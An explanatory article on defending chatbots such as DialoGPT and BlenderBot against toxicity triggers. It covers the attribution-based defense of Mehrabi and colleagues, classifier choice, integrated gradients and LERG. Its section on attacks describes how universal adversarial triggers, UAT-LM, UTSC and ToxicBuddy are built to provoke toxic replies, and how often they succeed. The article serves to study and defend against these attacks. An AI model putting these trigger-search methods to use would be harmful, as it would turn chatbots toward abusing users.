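# Attribution-Based Defenses Against Toxicity Triggers in Dialogue

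## How a user's words can make a chatbot toxic

Open-domain chatbots converse on any subject a user raises, unlike task-oriented chatbots, which do specific jobs such as booking a table. Researchers trained the best-known open-domain chatbots of 2019 to 2022 on internet conversations between strangers, which included insults, and some user messages make these chatbots reply with abuse or hate. A trigger is a word or phrase in the user's message that makes such a toxic reply likely. Ordinary users run into triggers by accident, and attackers can search for them with software.

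The obvious remedy is to check every reply and replace an abusive one with a stock sentence that changes the subject. That stops the abuse, but a user who asked about a football team may reasonably be annoyed by an invitation to discuss e-books. Attribution-based defenses instead identify which words in the user's message caused the toxic reply, hide or weaken those words, and have the chatbot answer again, in the hope that the new answer still fits the conversation. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) proposed the central version in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* and tested it against attacks they had largely built themselves. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attacks were to withstand.

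### The chatbots

Microsoft's DialoGPT (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, and was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment chains of 2005 to 2017, about 1.8 billion words. The team removed every exchange whose reply matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases, and left out many forums that seemed likely to be offensive. The model still produced what they called "occasional toxic outputs", so they withheld the code that turns its probabilities into replies. They also warned that the model might agree with unethical or offensive statements.

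In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained Facebook's BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a smaller, more select set of conversations between crowdworkers instructed to avoid toxic language. When the conversation so far came from Reddit, an automatic classifier flagged 17.8% of the smallest model's replies before fine-tuning and 9.5% after. The classifier flagged 18.5% of the human replies, so the model's rate before fine-tuning was roughly what faithful imitation would give. On the politer crowdworker conversations, the model's rate fell from 12.1% to 1.6%. Roller and colleagues still doubted that clean training data could solve the problem, because generative models tend to copy their context, and an unsafe message from a user could still provoke an unsafe reply.

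The way these models write explains why the context matters so much. They produce a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. DialoGPT joins all the turns so far into one long text and computes, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A decoding rule then makes the choice. It may take the most probable token, keep several partial replies going and extend the best of them (beam search), or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the step repeats until the reply ends. If the conversation so far, *S*, consists of tokens 1 to *m*, and the reply, *T*, of tokens *m*+1 to *N*, the probability of the whole reply is

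$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The probability of each word in the chatbot's reply depends on the user's message, so a single word in the message can make an insult more likely anywhere in the reply. Once the chatbot writes an insult, the rest of the reply depends on that insult too.

These chatbots are now obsolete as products. Microsoft no longer maintains DialoGPT and recommends a successor, GODEL, to everyone except people reproducing old results. The owner of ParlAI, the code library that housed BlenderBot, made the library read-only in November 2023. Toxicity was still a problem when Meta AI announced a 175-billion-parameter version of the chatbot in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), and the company required demo users to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. The large language models that replaced these chatbots still generate each token from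 the conversation so far, so later researchers could apply the same defensive idea to them.

### Classifiers, perplexity and attribution

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or hateful. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text from 0 to 1, and chatbot researchers commonly call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Mehrabi and colleagues used it alongside two other classifiers, Toxic-bert and ParlAI's Safety classifier. They found that Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three and the Safety classifier the most, while Perspective API agreed best with human judgment. Much of the evidence on toxic chatbots rests on Perspective API, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to rerun these experiments with the same classifier. In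 *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the measuring tools that language research depends on.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 39 means the model predicted each token about as well, on average, as someone guessing among 39 equally likely options. Gibberish has higher perplexity than fluent text, so a defender can catch clumsy attacks by rejecting messages with extremely high perplexity.

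Attribution scores each input token by how much it contributed to a model's output. Suppose a user writes "My neighbor is a muppet, should I invite him over?" and the chatbot answers "No, he is an idiot." One way to score "muppet" is to remove it and recompute the probability of "idiot". The more the probability falls, the higher the score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes this removal test as common but computationally demanding, because measuring each effect means running the model again. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also covers two alternatives. One uses gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in a token's internal representation. The other uses attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each earlier token. Reading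 attention weights takes little computation, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that simple averages of them have proved unreliable.

### The attacks

The oldest of the attacks is the universal adversarial trigger, or UAT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short string of tokens that would push a model toward a chosen output when placed in front of any input. For text generators they chose racist output, and they optimized the string to make a set of toxic sentences as probable as possible as the continuation. Finding a trigger requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's gradients, but anyone can paste in a trigger that has already been found. Wallace and colleagues optimized a six-token string on the smallest GPT-2, which then produced explicit racism in 63 of 100 samples. With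 the same string and no further optimization, a model three times the size did so in 58% of samples.

That objective doesn't reward readable text, so the strings are usually nonsense. Mehrabi and colleagues measured their average perplexity with GPT-2 at about 10<sup>7</sup>, compared with about 39 for DialoGPT conversations with no attack. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so GPT-2 predicted the strings far worse than chance. A perplexity filter would easily stop them. They are also useless against a voice assistant, because speech recognition would never produce them.

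UAT-LM (LM stands for language model) adds a fluency term, so that the optimization also favors triggers to which the model assigns high probability. Average perplexity dropped a thousandfold, to about 10<sup>4</sup>, but no user would type text with perplexity that high. The fluency term also doesn't depend on the conversation, so even a readable trigger can be unrelated to what was said before it.

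Mehrabi and colleagues' third attack, the unigram trigger with selection criteria (UTSC), uses the chatbot itself to write the attacker's messages. The attacker gives DialoGPT the conversation so far and a single-token trigger, and DialoGPT writes candidate messages that read like a plausible next turn. Toxicity classifiers score ten candidates, and the attacker sends one of them. UTSC-1 sends the most toxic candidate. UTSC-2 sends the least toxic candidate that still counts as toxic, or the most toxic one if none does. UTSC-3 sends the least toxic candidate overall. UTSC-1 messages had an average perplexity of about 160, four times that of ordinary DialoGPT chat, but a filter strict enough to block them would presumably block many real users too.

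### How often they worked

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the attacks in 100 conversations of ten turns each, with DialoGPT-small (117 million parameters) as both attacker and defender. Half the conversations opened with a sentence from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of dialogues on mostly neutral topics, and half with a sentence from Reddit on more sensitive topics. The attack came on the third turn, so that the attacking message had earlier turns to fit in with. Attack effectiveness is the share of the 100 conversations in which the defender replied toxically.

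Human raters put that share at around 20% for UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1 alike, close to Perspective API's figure. Three crowdworkers judged each conversation, with moderate agreement on toxicity, and rated UTSC-1 the most fluent, relevant and coherent of the attacks. Toxic-bert and Perspective API ranked UTSC-1 and UAT-LM highest, while the Safety classifier ranked plain UAT highest. The neutral openings gave no protection. Attempts to provoke DialoGPT by hand succeeded in 10% of cases.

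The attacker was probably not just exploiting quirks of the classifiers that UTSC uses to choose its message. When it selected messages with Toxic-bert alone, Perspective API and the Safety classifier still flagged the replies at comparable rates, and the human raters' judgments did not depend on any classifier.

The small sample is a bigger limitation. With 20 toxic replies in 100 conversations, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Mehrabi and colleagues are right that even a 10% rate would be serious for a chatbot with many users, but each attack leaves the defense only about twenty toxic replies to repair, which is a small sample for measuring how well it works.

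The attack also depends on rude messages drawing toxic replies. On Perspective API's toxicity scale, UTSC-1 messages averaged 0.61 and the replies to them 0.21. The averages were 0.39 and 0.15 for UTSC-2, and 0.10 and 0.11 for UTSC-3. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title refers to the messages' fluency and fit with the conversation. The average UTSC-1 message scored well above the usual toxicity threshold, so a classifier run on the user's messages would have caught many of them.

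Civil messages can also make a chatbot toxic, though less often. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed a million posts from 4chan's politics board to each of two chatbots and found that some harmless-looking posts drew toxic replies. Questions seemed to do this more than statements, and race and politics were common themes. The researchers then trained a generator, ToxicBuddy, to write more such messages, and tried 3,000 of them on three chatbots they had not used to build it. The table gives the share of exchanges in which a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply, as scored by Perspective API.

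| Messages sent | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| Adversarial messages written by people | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| Polite crowdworker conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| UAT-LM, adapted | 0% | not run | 2.00% |

Refined versions of ToxicBuddy scored above 10% on BlenderBot-large and DialoGPT. UAT-LM (last row), which had been among the strongest attacks of Mehrabi and colleagues, scored 0% on one chatbot and 2% on the other, even though it needs white-box access and ToxicBuddy does not.

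The comparison is not quite fair. Si and colleagues put the trigger before Reddit text in a single exchange, with no earlier conversation, and counted only messages that scored as non-toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues had attributed much of UAT-LM's success to its more toxic triggers, so this count excludes its best attempts. The 20% and 2% figures can therefore both be correct. The comparison also left out UTSC-1, the more natural attack.

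The attacks used to test the defense seem only moderately strong, and the effective ones relied on openly toxic words, which are probably the easiest thing for an attribution method to find. UTSC-3, the variant built to send the mildest messages, was the weakest of the set and so barely tested the defense. ToxicBuddy's questions are a harder case because often no single word in them looks toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues concede that a method working token by token may fail on subtler cases with no clearly toxic token. Their attackers also chose messages without regard to how the defense worked.

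The two-stage attribution defense starts once the chatbot has drafted a reply. A toxicity classifier checks the draft, and the defense continues past this check, called the gate, only if the classifier flags the draft. An attribution method then finds the L1 token, the token in the reply that contributes most to the toxic classification ("idiot", in the exchange about the neighbor). A second attribution method finds the L2 token, the token in the user's message that did most to produce the L1 token, which would be "muppet". The defender masks the L2 token, hiding it from the chatbot, and generates a new reply. If the classifier flags that reply too, the defender masks more of the message and repeats the process until a reply passes.

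## Flagging a toxic reply and finding the words that make it toxic

### Checking the reply instead of the message

Mehrabi and colleagues check the chatbot's draft reply with Toxic-bert, a free classifier that the company Unitary publishes in a package called Detoxify. If the draft scores below the threshold, the user receives it unchanged.

A defender could run the classifier on the user's message instead and stop the trouble before the chatbot writes anything. But toxic messages and toxic replies coincide less often than one might expect. Si and colleagues scored both sides of each exchange with Perspective API. When they sent 4chan posts to a small version of BlenderBot, the exchanges split like this:

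| | Toxic reply | Harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic message | 3.17% | 24.98% |
| Harmless message | 5.21% | 66.64% |

A filter that checked only the incoming message would have flagged 28% of these exchanges, but nearly nine in ten of those already had a harmless reply. It would also have missed 62% of the toxic replies, because they answered harmless messages. 4chan is an extreme source, but results were similar for posts from four Reddit forums. Across all ten pairings of two chatbots with five forums, 85% to 96% of toxic messages received a harmless reply, and 38% to 62% of toxic replies answered harmless messages.

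If a user writes "My brother called me an idiot, how do we make up?" and the chatbot gives sensible advice, a gate that checks the reply for toxicity does not flag the exchange. The gate can flag an insulting reply even when the user only asked an innocent question about a politician.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the reply gate works. Perspective API labeled which replies were toxic, so a gate that used Perspective API would be perfect by definition, while a real gate makes mistakes. Checking the reply also adds a delay, because the chatbot has to finish a draft before the user can see any of it. Still, checking the reply seems well justified to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

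### Integrated gradients

Once Toxic-bert flags a reply, Mehrabi and colleagues look for the L1 token with transformers-interpret, an open-source library that explains text classifiers' outputs. Its documentation, *Transformers Interpret*, lists integrated gradients and a variant, layer integrated gradients, as the library's core attribution methods.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to repair a fault in a simpler method. The simpler method multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Their counterexample is a network with a single input:

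$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function *f* therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the simple method gives *x* no credit, even though changing *x* from 0 to 2 caused the output's entire increase from 0 to 1.

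Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and accumulates the gradients along the way. For a model *F*, the score of input *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so

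$$\mathrm{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

which is exactly how much the output changed. This holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the baseline scores close to zero, the method in effect divides the toxicity score of the reply among its words.

Toxicity classifiers do flatten out in this way. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify scored three different abusive passages at 0.9951, 0.9956 and 0.9978. When a score is this close to 1, a small change to any word hardly moves it. If only the output flattened, every word's gradient would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of the words would stay the same. But flattening deeper inside the network can affect one word and not another, and then a plain gradient may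 rank the wrong word first.

For text, the inputs are embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent tokens. A program can't shrink the word "idiot" by half, so it shrinks the word's embedding instead. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* describes the standard approach, which takes the gradients of the output with respect to the word-embedding layer. Adding up the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding gives one score for the token.

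Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, although it doesn't correspond to any real word. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the least important word possible. In a translation system, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set everything else to zero. Any input that is the same in the baseline and the text scores zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

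A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't. Each point requires a gradient computation in the classifier, but a defender runs these computations only when the gate has flagged a reply.

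The method's scores depend only on the function that a network computes, not on how the network is built. It is the only method of its type that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts it as a canonical choice because several sets of axioms single it out, but adds that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

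Attribution methods can differ in how they divide credit between inputs that work only in combination. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When its inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit for the rise in output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". The choice matters for an insult like "pea brain", whose two words are harmless separately, because the defense selects a single L1 token and the method might put nearly all the weight on either word.

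### The L1 token in a short reply

Take the reply "No, he is an idiot." Suppose that Toxic-bert scores it at 0.90 and the baseline at 0.02. By completeness, the token scores must add up to 0.88. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| No | −0.02 |
| he | 0.05 |
| is | 0.02 |
| an | 0.03 |
| idiot | 0.80 |

The L1 token is "idiot". The negative score for "No" means that the word pushed the classifier slightly away from a toxic verdict.

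The *Transformers Interpret* library evidently rescales the scores it prints. In its example, a sentiment classifier reads "I love you, I like you", and "love" scores 0.78, with smaller scores for the other words. The scores add up to about 2.08, which is too large to be a change in a probability, but their squares add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the words or the L1 token, but it removes the total toxicity that was divided among the words, so a barely toxic reply and a vicious one can produce the same list.

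Splitting words into pieces causes another problem, because the library scores each piece separately. In its example of a classifier that picks out names, "Macron" becomes "macro" and "n". When the classifier labels "macro" as part of a person's name, "macro" scores 0.38 and "n" scores −0.26. An unusual insult could split in the same way, leaving only a fragment as the L1 token. Toxic-bert and DialoGPT also split words differently, so the defender has to match the classifier's token to the chatbot's before tracing it.

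Mehrabi and colleagues judged this step only by whether the whole defense worked and did not compare L1 tokens with the words people would choose, so it is hard to say how often the step picks the right word. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such comparisons are difficult to interpret anyway, because a strange attribution may come from a bad attribution method or from a model that relies on a strange feature. They applied integrated gradients to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the name "charles" pushed it toward "yes or no". The attribution probably reflected a silly rule that the classifier had learned. Likewise, the L1 token shows why Toxic-bert flagged a reply, which is useful to a defender only if the reason is a good one.

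### Choosing a classifier and a threshold

The defender detects a toxic reply by running a classifier on it, a step Mehrabi and colleagues describe as "rather straightforward". The classifier is easy to run, but its labels are often wrong.

A classifier's precision is the share of the texts it flags that people also consider toxic, and its recall is the share of the texts people consider toxic that it flags. Three researchers on Si and colleagues' team labeled 950 sentences, a mixture of messages to chatbots and chatbot replies, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They treated the majority vote as correct and compared the three classifiers that Mehrabi and colleagues used.

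Two recent papers test large language models as toxicity detectors on Reddit posts. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) covers communities devoted to otome games, a genre of romance games, and includes Perspective API for comparison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 766 posts from communities that discuss AI, and its annotators marked 112 of the posts as toxic. The table gives the results from all three studies. Results can be compared only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in how much toxicity they contain.

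| Texts | Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and chatbot replies | Toxic-bert | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| | Perspective API | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| | Safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Posts about otome games | Perspective API | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Posts about AI | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 |

At these rates, more than half of Toxic-bert's alarms would be false, and about a third of the toxic replies would reach the user. Precision also depends on how common toxicity is, so on ordinary conversations, where toxic replies are rare, it would presumably be worse. (Si and colleagues' text puts the Safety classifier's recall at 0.21 instead of 0.27, but only 0.27 fits their combined score.)

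Mehrabi and colleagues ranked Toxic-bert as the least sensitive of the three classifiers, but the figures from Si and colleagues reverse that ranking. Toxic-bert flagged about 1.5 times as many sentences as the human majority did, Perspective API about 1.2 times as many, and the Safety classifier only about a third as many. The difference in texts may explain the reversal, since Mehrabi and colleagues scored DialoGPT conversations under attack, while many of Si and colleagues' sentences were forum posts. Either way, a defender can't rely on a published ranking and needs to test candidate classifiers on replies from the chatbot being defended.

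Perspective API is no longer a practical option for a new system. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026, ahead of the API's closure at the end of the year, and offers no help with moving to another service. The API was never suited to finding L1 tokens, because it returns scores but not the gradients that integrated gradients requires.

Large language models seem to be the natural replacement for the gate, but their accuracy varies widely. GPT-4o mini did far better than Perspective API on the otome posts, but the larger GPT-4o caught only a tenth of the toxic ones. GPT-5-mini caught almost all the toxic posts about AI, but half of what it flagged was harmless. GPT-5.4-mini struck the best balance of the eight language models that Zhang and colleagues tried, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

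Language models used to flag toxicity also have their own biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found that Claude Haiku flagged 12% of harmless news comments that contained no "you" or similar word and 51% of those that contained four or more. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. Chatbots constantly address the user, so this bias would be a serious problem for a gate on their replies, but Haiku did not show it on conversations between people and chatbots. A model may therefore do better or worse on chatbot replies than its results on online comments suggest.

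A language model behind an API gives the defender no gradients either, so a second, open classifier would have to find the L1 token. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest such stand-ins for models that can't be inspected, but concede that the defense may then be less effective. Completeness helps explain why, because if a language model flags a reply that Toxic-bert scores at only 0.05, there is almost no score to divide among the words, and the highest-scoring word may be little more than noise. Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma could in principle both flag the reply and find the token. Hartmann and colleagues point out that these models take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic.

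The other choice is the threshold above which a reply counts as toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues kept the developers' default settings for Toxic-bert and the Safety classifier, and used the customary 0.5 for Perspective API. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more abuse. The score gives little guidance on where to set the threshold, because it doesn't measure how severe the abuse is or how many people would object to it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective API's scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, a much larger share than a chatbot would normally produce. Researchers have used other thresholds, such as 0.7, often without reporting them.

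Tuning the threshold has limits. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective API with human judgments of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. No threshold gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, above 0.33. With Detoxify, blatant abuse scores so close to 1 that it would probably exceed any reasonable threshold, so the choice of threshold matters mainly for borderline replies.

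A downloaded classifier such as Toxic-bert doesn't change after the defender chooses a threshold for it, but Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective API without announcing it. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A threshold that suited the old version could have been badly wrong for the new one.

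### Where the two steps fail

Some replies are toxic without containing a toxic word. Si and colleagues list one in which the speaker claims not to know one successful person of a particular race. The majority of human annotators marked it as toxic, but Perspective API did not. Hartmann and colleagues report that the API systematically missed implicit hate of this kind, which depends on background knowledge. A defender who looks only at flagged replies will never notice these failures. Tests also miss them if the classifier used as the gate also scores the final replies, because every toxic reply it misses is then counted as a success. Finding these failures requires human readers, or at least an unrelated classifier.

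Suppose the gate does flag a reply like "I've met smarter doorknobs," in which no single word carries the insult. "Smarter" and "doorknobs" might each get a modest share of the score, with the rest spread thinly over the sentence. The program still returns a highest-scoring token, and the defender would trace that token back to the user's message as confidently as if it were "idiot." Mehrabi and colleagues concede this problem, which shows up as a flat list of scores. A defender could reasonably discard the reply when the scores are flat instead of trying to repair it.

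Agreement with a toxic message is harder to catch. A user writes "Everyone from that town is an idiot, right?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, totally." The gate scores only the reply, which contains no toxic words, so the defense never starts. DialoGPT's makers had warned of this failure. Hartmann and colleagues criticize most classifiers of that period more generally for judging a text in isolation, although its meaning depends on who is speaking and what came before.

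The obvious remedy is to give the classifier the user's message together with the reply, but a rude message followed by a polite answer could then trip the gate, which checking the reply was meant to avoid. The highest-scoring word might also be one the user wrote. Language models that can read the exchange as a conversation should do better in principle, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Yue measured how much more often a comment is toxic when it answers a toxic comment. Showing the earlier comment strengthened this link in human ratings but weakened it in every language model's ratings. These were news comments, so the result may not carry over to chatbots, but it shows that a model given the context won't necessarily use it as people do.

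The gate also raises false alarms, and the most troubling ones involve words that name social groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues review later studies, which found that Perspective API flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and missed much of the hate directed at the same groups. Toxic-bert probably shares some of these problems, since Detoxify's training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities, and of high scores for profanity "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

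The L1 token is informative here. If the gate flags a friendly reply and the L1 token is "gay", anyone who reads the log can see the mistake, and a defender who collects L1 tokens over many conversations could spot the pattern quickly. Without such a check, the defense treats the word as an insult and searches the user's message for whatever produced it. If the user has just mentioned being gay, that would most likely be the same word, and the chatbot would then answer a version of the message with the user's identity removed.

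## Tracing the toxic reply back to the user's words

After identifying "idiot" as the word that got the reply flagged, the defender looks for the L2 token, the word in the user's message that did most to produce "idiot". Mehrabi and colleagues find it with LERG (local explanation of response generation), which Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*. LERG deletes parts of the message and measures how the probability of each word in the reply changes.

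### Scoring by deletion

Deleting one word at a time fails to identify triggers when two words have the same effect. Suppose a user calls the neighbor both a muppet and a clown. The chatbot writes "idiot" with probability 0.01 if the message contains neither word, 0.38 if it contains either one alone, and 0.40 if it contains both. Deleting just one of the words lowers the probability by only 0.02, so neither appears to cause the insult.

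LERG avoids this by measuring each word's effect in many versions of the message, including versions that lack other words. For message token *x<sub>i</sub>* and reply token *y<sub>j</sub>*, the main variant, LERG_S, defines the score as

$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{x_i\},\, y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})\Big]$$

Here *x̃* is a random selection of the message's other tokens, *y<sub>&lt;j</sub>* is the part of the reply before *y<sub>j</sub>*, and *P* is the probability the chatbot assigns. The bracket compares two versions of the message that differ only in whether they contain *x<sub>i</sub>*. In the example, "muppet" and "clown" each score 1.84, although deleting either one from the full message lowers the log probability by only 0.05.

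A 20-token message has more than a million possible versions, so in practice LERG_S draws *m* random selections and takes the average:

$$\Phi_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[\log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x}^{(k)} \cup \{x_i\},\, y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x}^{(k)},\, y_{<j})\Big]$$

The result is a table with a row for each message token and a column for each reply token. The L2 token is the message token with the highest score in the L1 token's column.

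LERG_S closely follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to the groups they could join. The main change is that LERG_S compares log probabilities instead of probabilities. If a deletion cuts the probability of one word in the chatbot's reply from 0.90 to 0.45 and that of another from 0.02 to 0.01, the plain difference is 45 times larger for the first word, but the difference in logarithms is the same for both because each probability was halved.

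The other variant, LERG_L, uses regression. It adapts LIME, a method that explains a classifier by deleting random parts of an input and fitting a linear model to the results. LERG_L records each version of the message as a vector *z*, with a 1 for every token that remains and a 0 for every token deleted. It then looks for the scores that best predict what fraction of the original probability survives:

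$$\Phi_j = \arg\min_{\Phi_j}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left(\frac{P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})}{P(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})} - \Phi_j^{\top} z\right)^2$$

### A message with two words that matter

Suppose that only two words in the user's message matter, "neighbor" (A) and "muppet" (B), and that the chatbot gives "idiot" these probabilities:

| Words left in the message | Probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|
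| Neither | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Adding A doubles the probability if B is absent and quadruples it if B is present. Adding B multiplies it by 10 without A and by 20 with A. LERG_S averages the logarithms:

$$\Phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.01} + \ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.10}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.69 + 1.39) = 1.04$$

$$\Phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.01} + \ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.02}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.30 + 3.00) = 2.65$$

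B is the L2 token. Masking it cuts the probability of "idiot" from 0.40 to 0.02, while masking A would cut it only to 0.10. The two scores add up to 3.69, or ln 40, which matches the 40-fold increase in the probability of "idiot" caused by the whole message.

LERG_L selects the same word by a narrower margin. If the regression gives the four cases equal weight, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.48.

"Neighbor" is harmless but gets a fair amount of credit, because LERG_S splits the extra effect of the combination evenly between the two words. This does no damage here, but in a message where no single word stands out, a defender could easily mask a harmless word that happened to accompany the trigger.

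### What Tuan and colleagues prove

Tuan and colleagues propose three properties that an explanation of a chatbot's reply should have, and prove that their method has all three. They say the ordinary Shapley value has only two and LIME has one.

They call the first property unbiased approximation. It requires the scores of all the pairs to add up, at least roughly, to the message's total effect on the reply:

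$$\sum_j \sum_i \Phi_{ij} \approx \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

where *P*(*y*) is the probability of the reply with no message at all. The sum of ln 40 in the example is the same property for one reply word.

Consistency requires a message word to have a higher score for one reply word than for another if deleting the message word always changes the first reply word more. Cause identification requires one message word to have a higher score than another for the same reply word if the first always makes that reply word more likely than the second would in its place.

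The defense relies mainly on cause identification, since the defense fixes the reply word and picks the message word with the highest score. But the guarantee applies only when one word beats the other in every version of the message, and a long message will often have some version in which it doesn't.

The adding-up property also holds less well in practice than in theory. Tuan and colleagues deleted at most half of a message at a time, to avoid giving the chatbot badly broken text, so their samples never included an empty message. With the same limit in the two-word example, A would score 1.39 and B 3.00, for a total of 4.38 instead of 3.69. B would still score more than twice as high as A, and the defender needs only the ranking.

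### LERG against gradients and attention

A defender could trace the L1 token with less computation by using gradients, or the attention weights that the chatbot already computed while writing the reply.

Tuan and colleagues compared these options in a user study of 200 conversations whose messages had at least ten tokens. People saw only the 20% of the message that a method scored highest, so "What would the roses cost me?" might shrink to "roses cost". They then had to pick the real reply from four candidates. Of the three wrong candidates, one came from elsewhere in the same conversation and two came from other conversations. Three people judged each conversation for each method, for a total of 600 judgments per method.

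Two deletion tests measured how removing words affected the chatbot itself. The first removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the reply's perplexity rose. The second kept only those words and measured the reply's perplexity, which should be low if the method chose the right words. The table combines the user study with figures for the second test from Tuan and colleagues' code repository.

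| How the words were chosen | Right reply picked | Perplexity, 50% of words removed | Perplexity, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.0% | 11.57 | 12.43 |
| Shapley value | 53.7% | 12.14 | 13.63 |
| LERG_L | 48.0% | 12.01 | 13.89 |
| LIME | 46.4% | 12.35 | 14.34 |
| Gradient | 42.5% | 12.79 | 16.17 |
| At random | 36.2% | 13.18 | 17.84 |
| Attention | 34.8% | 13.47 | 16.98 |

Attention did no better than random words in the user study, and slightly worse in the deletion test when half the words were deleted. LERG_S came first on every measure. With 600 judgments per method, its 13.5-percentage-point lead over gradients is too large to be chance, but its 2.4-point lead over the Shapley value could well be. Most of the benefit seems to come from testing many combinations of deletions, with the logarithm adding a little more.

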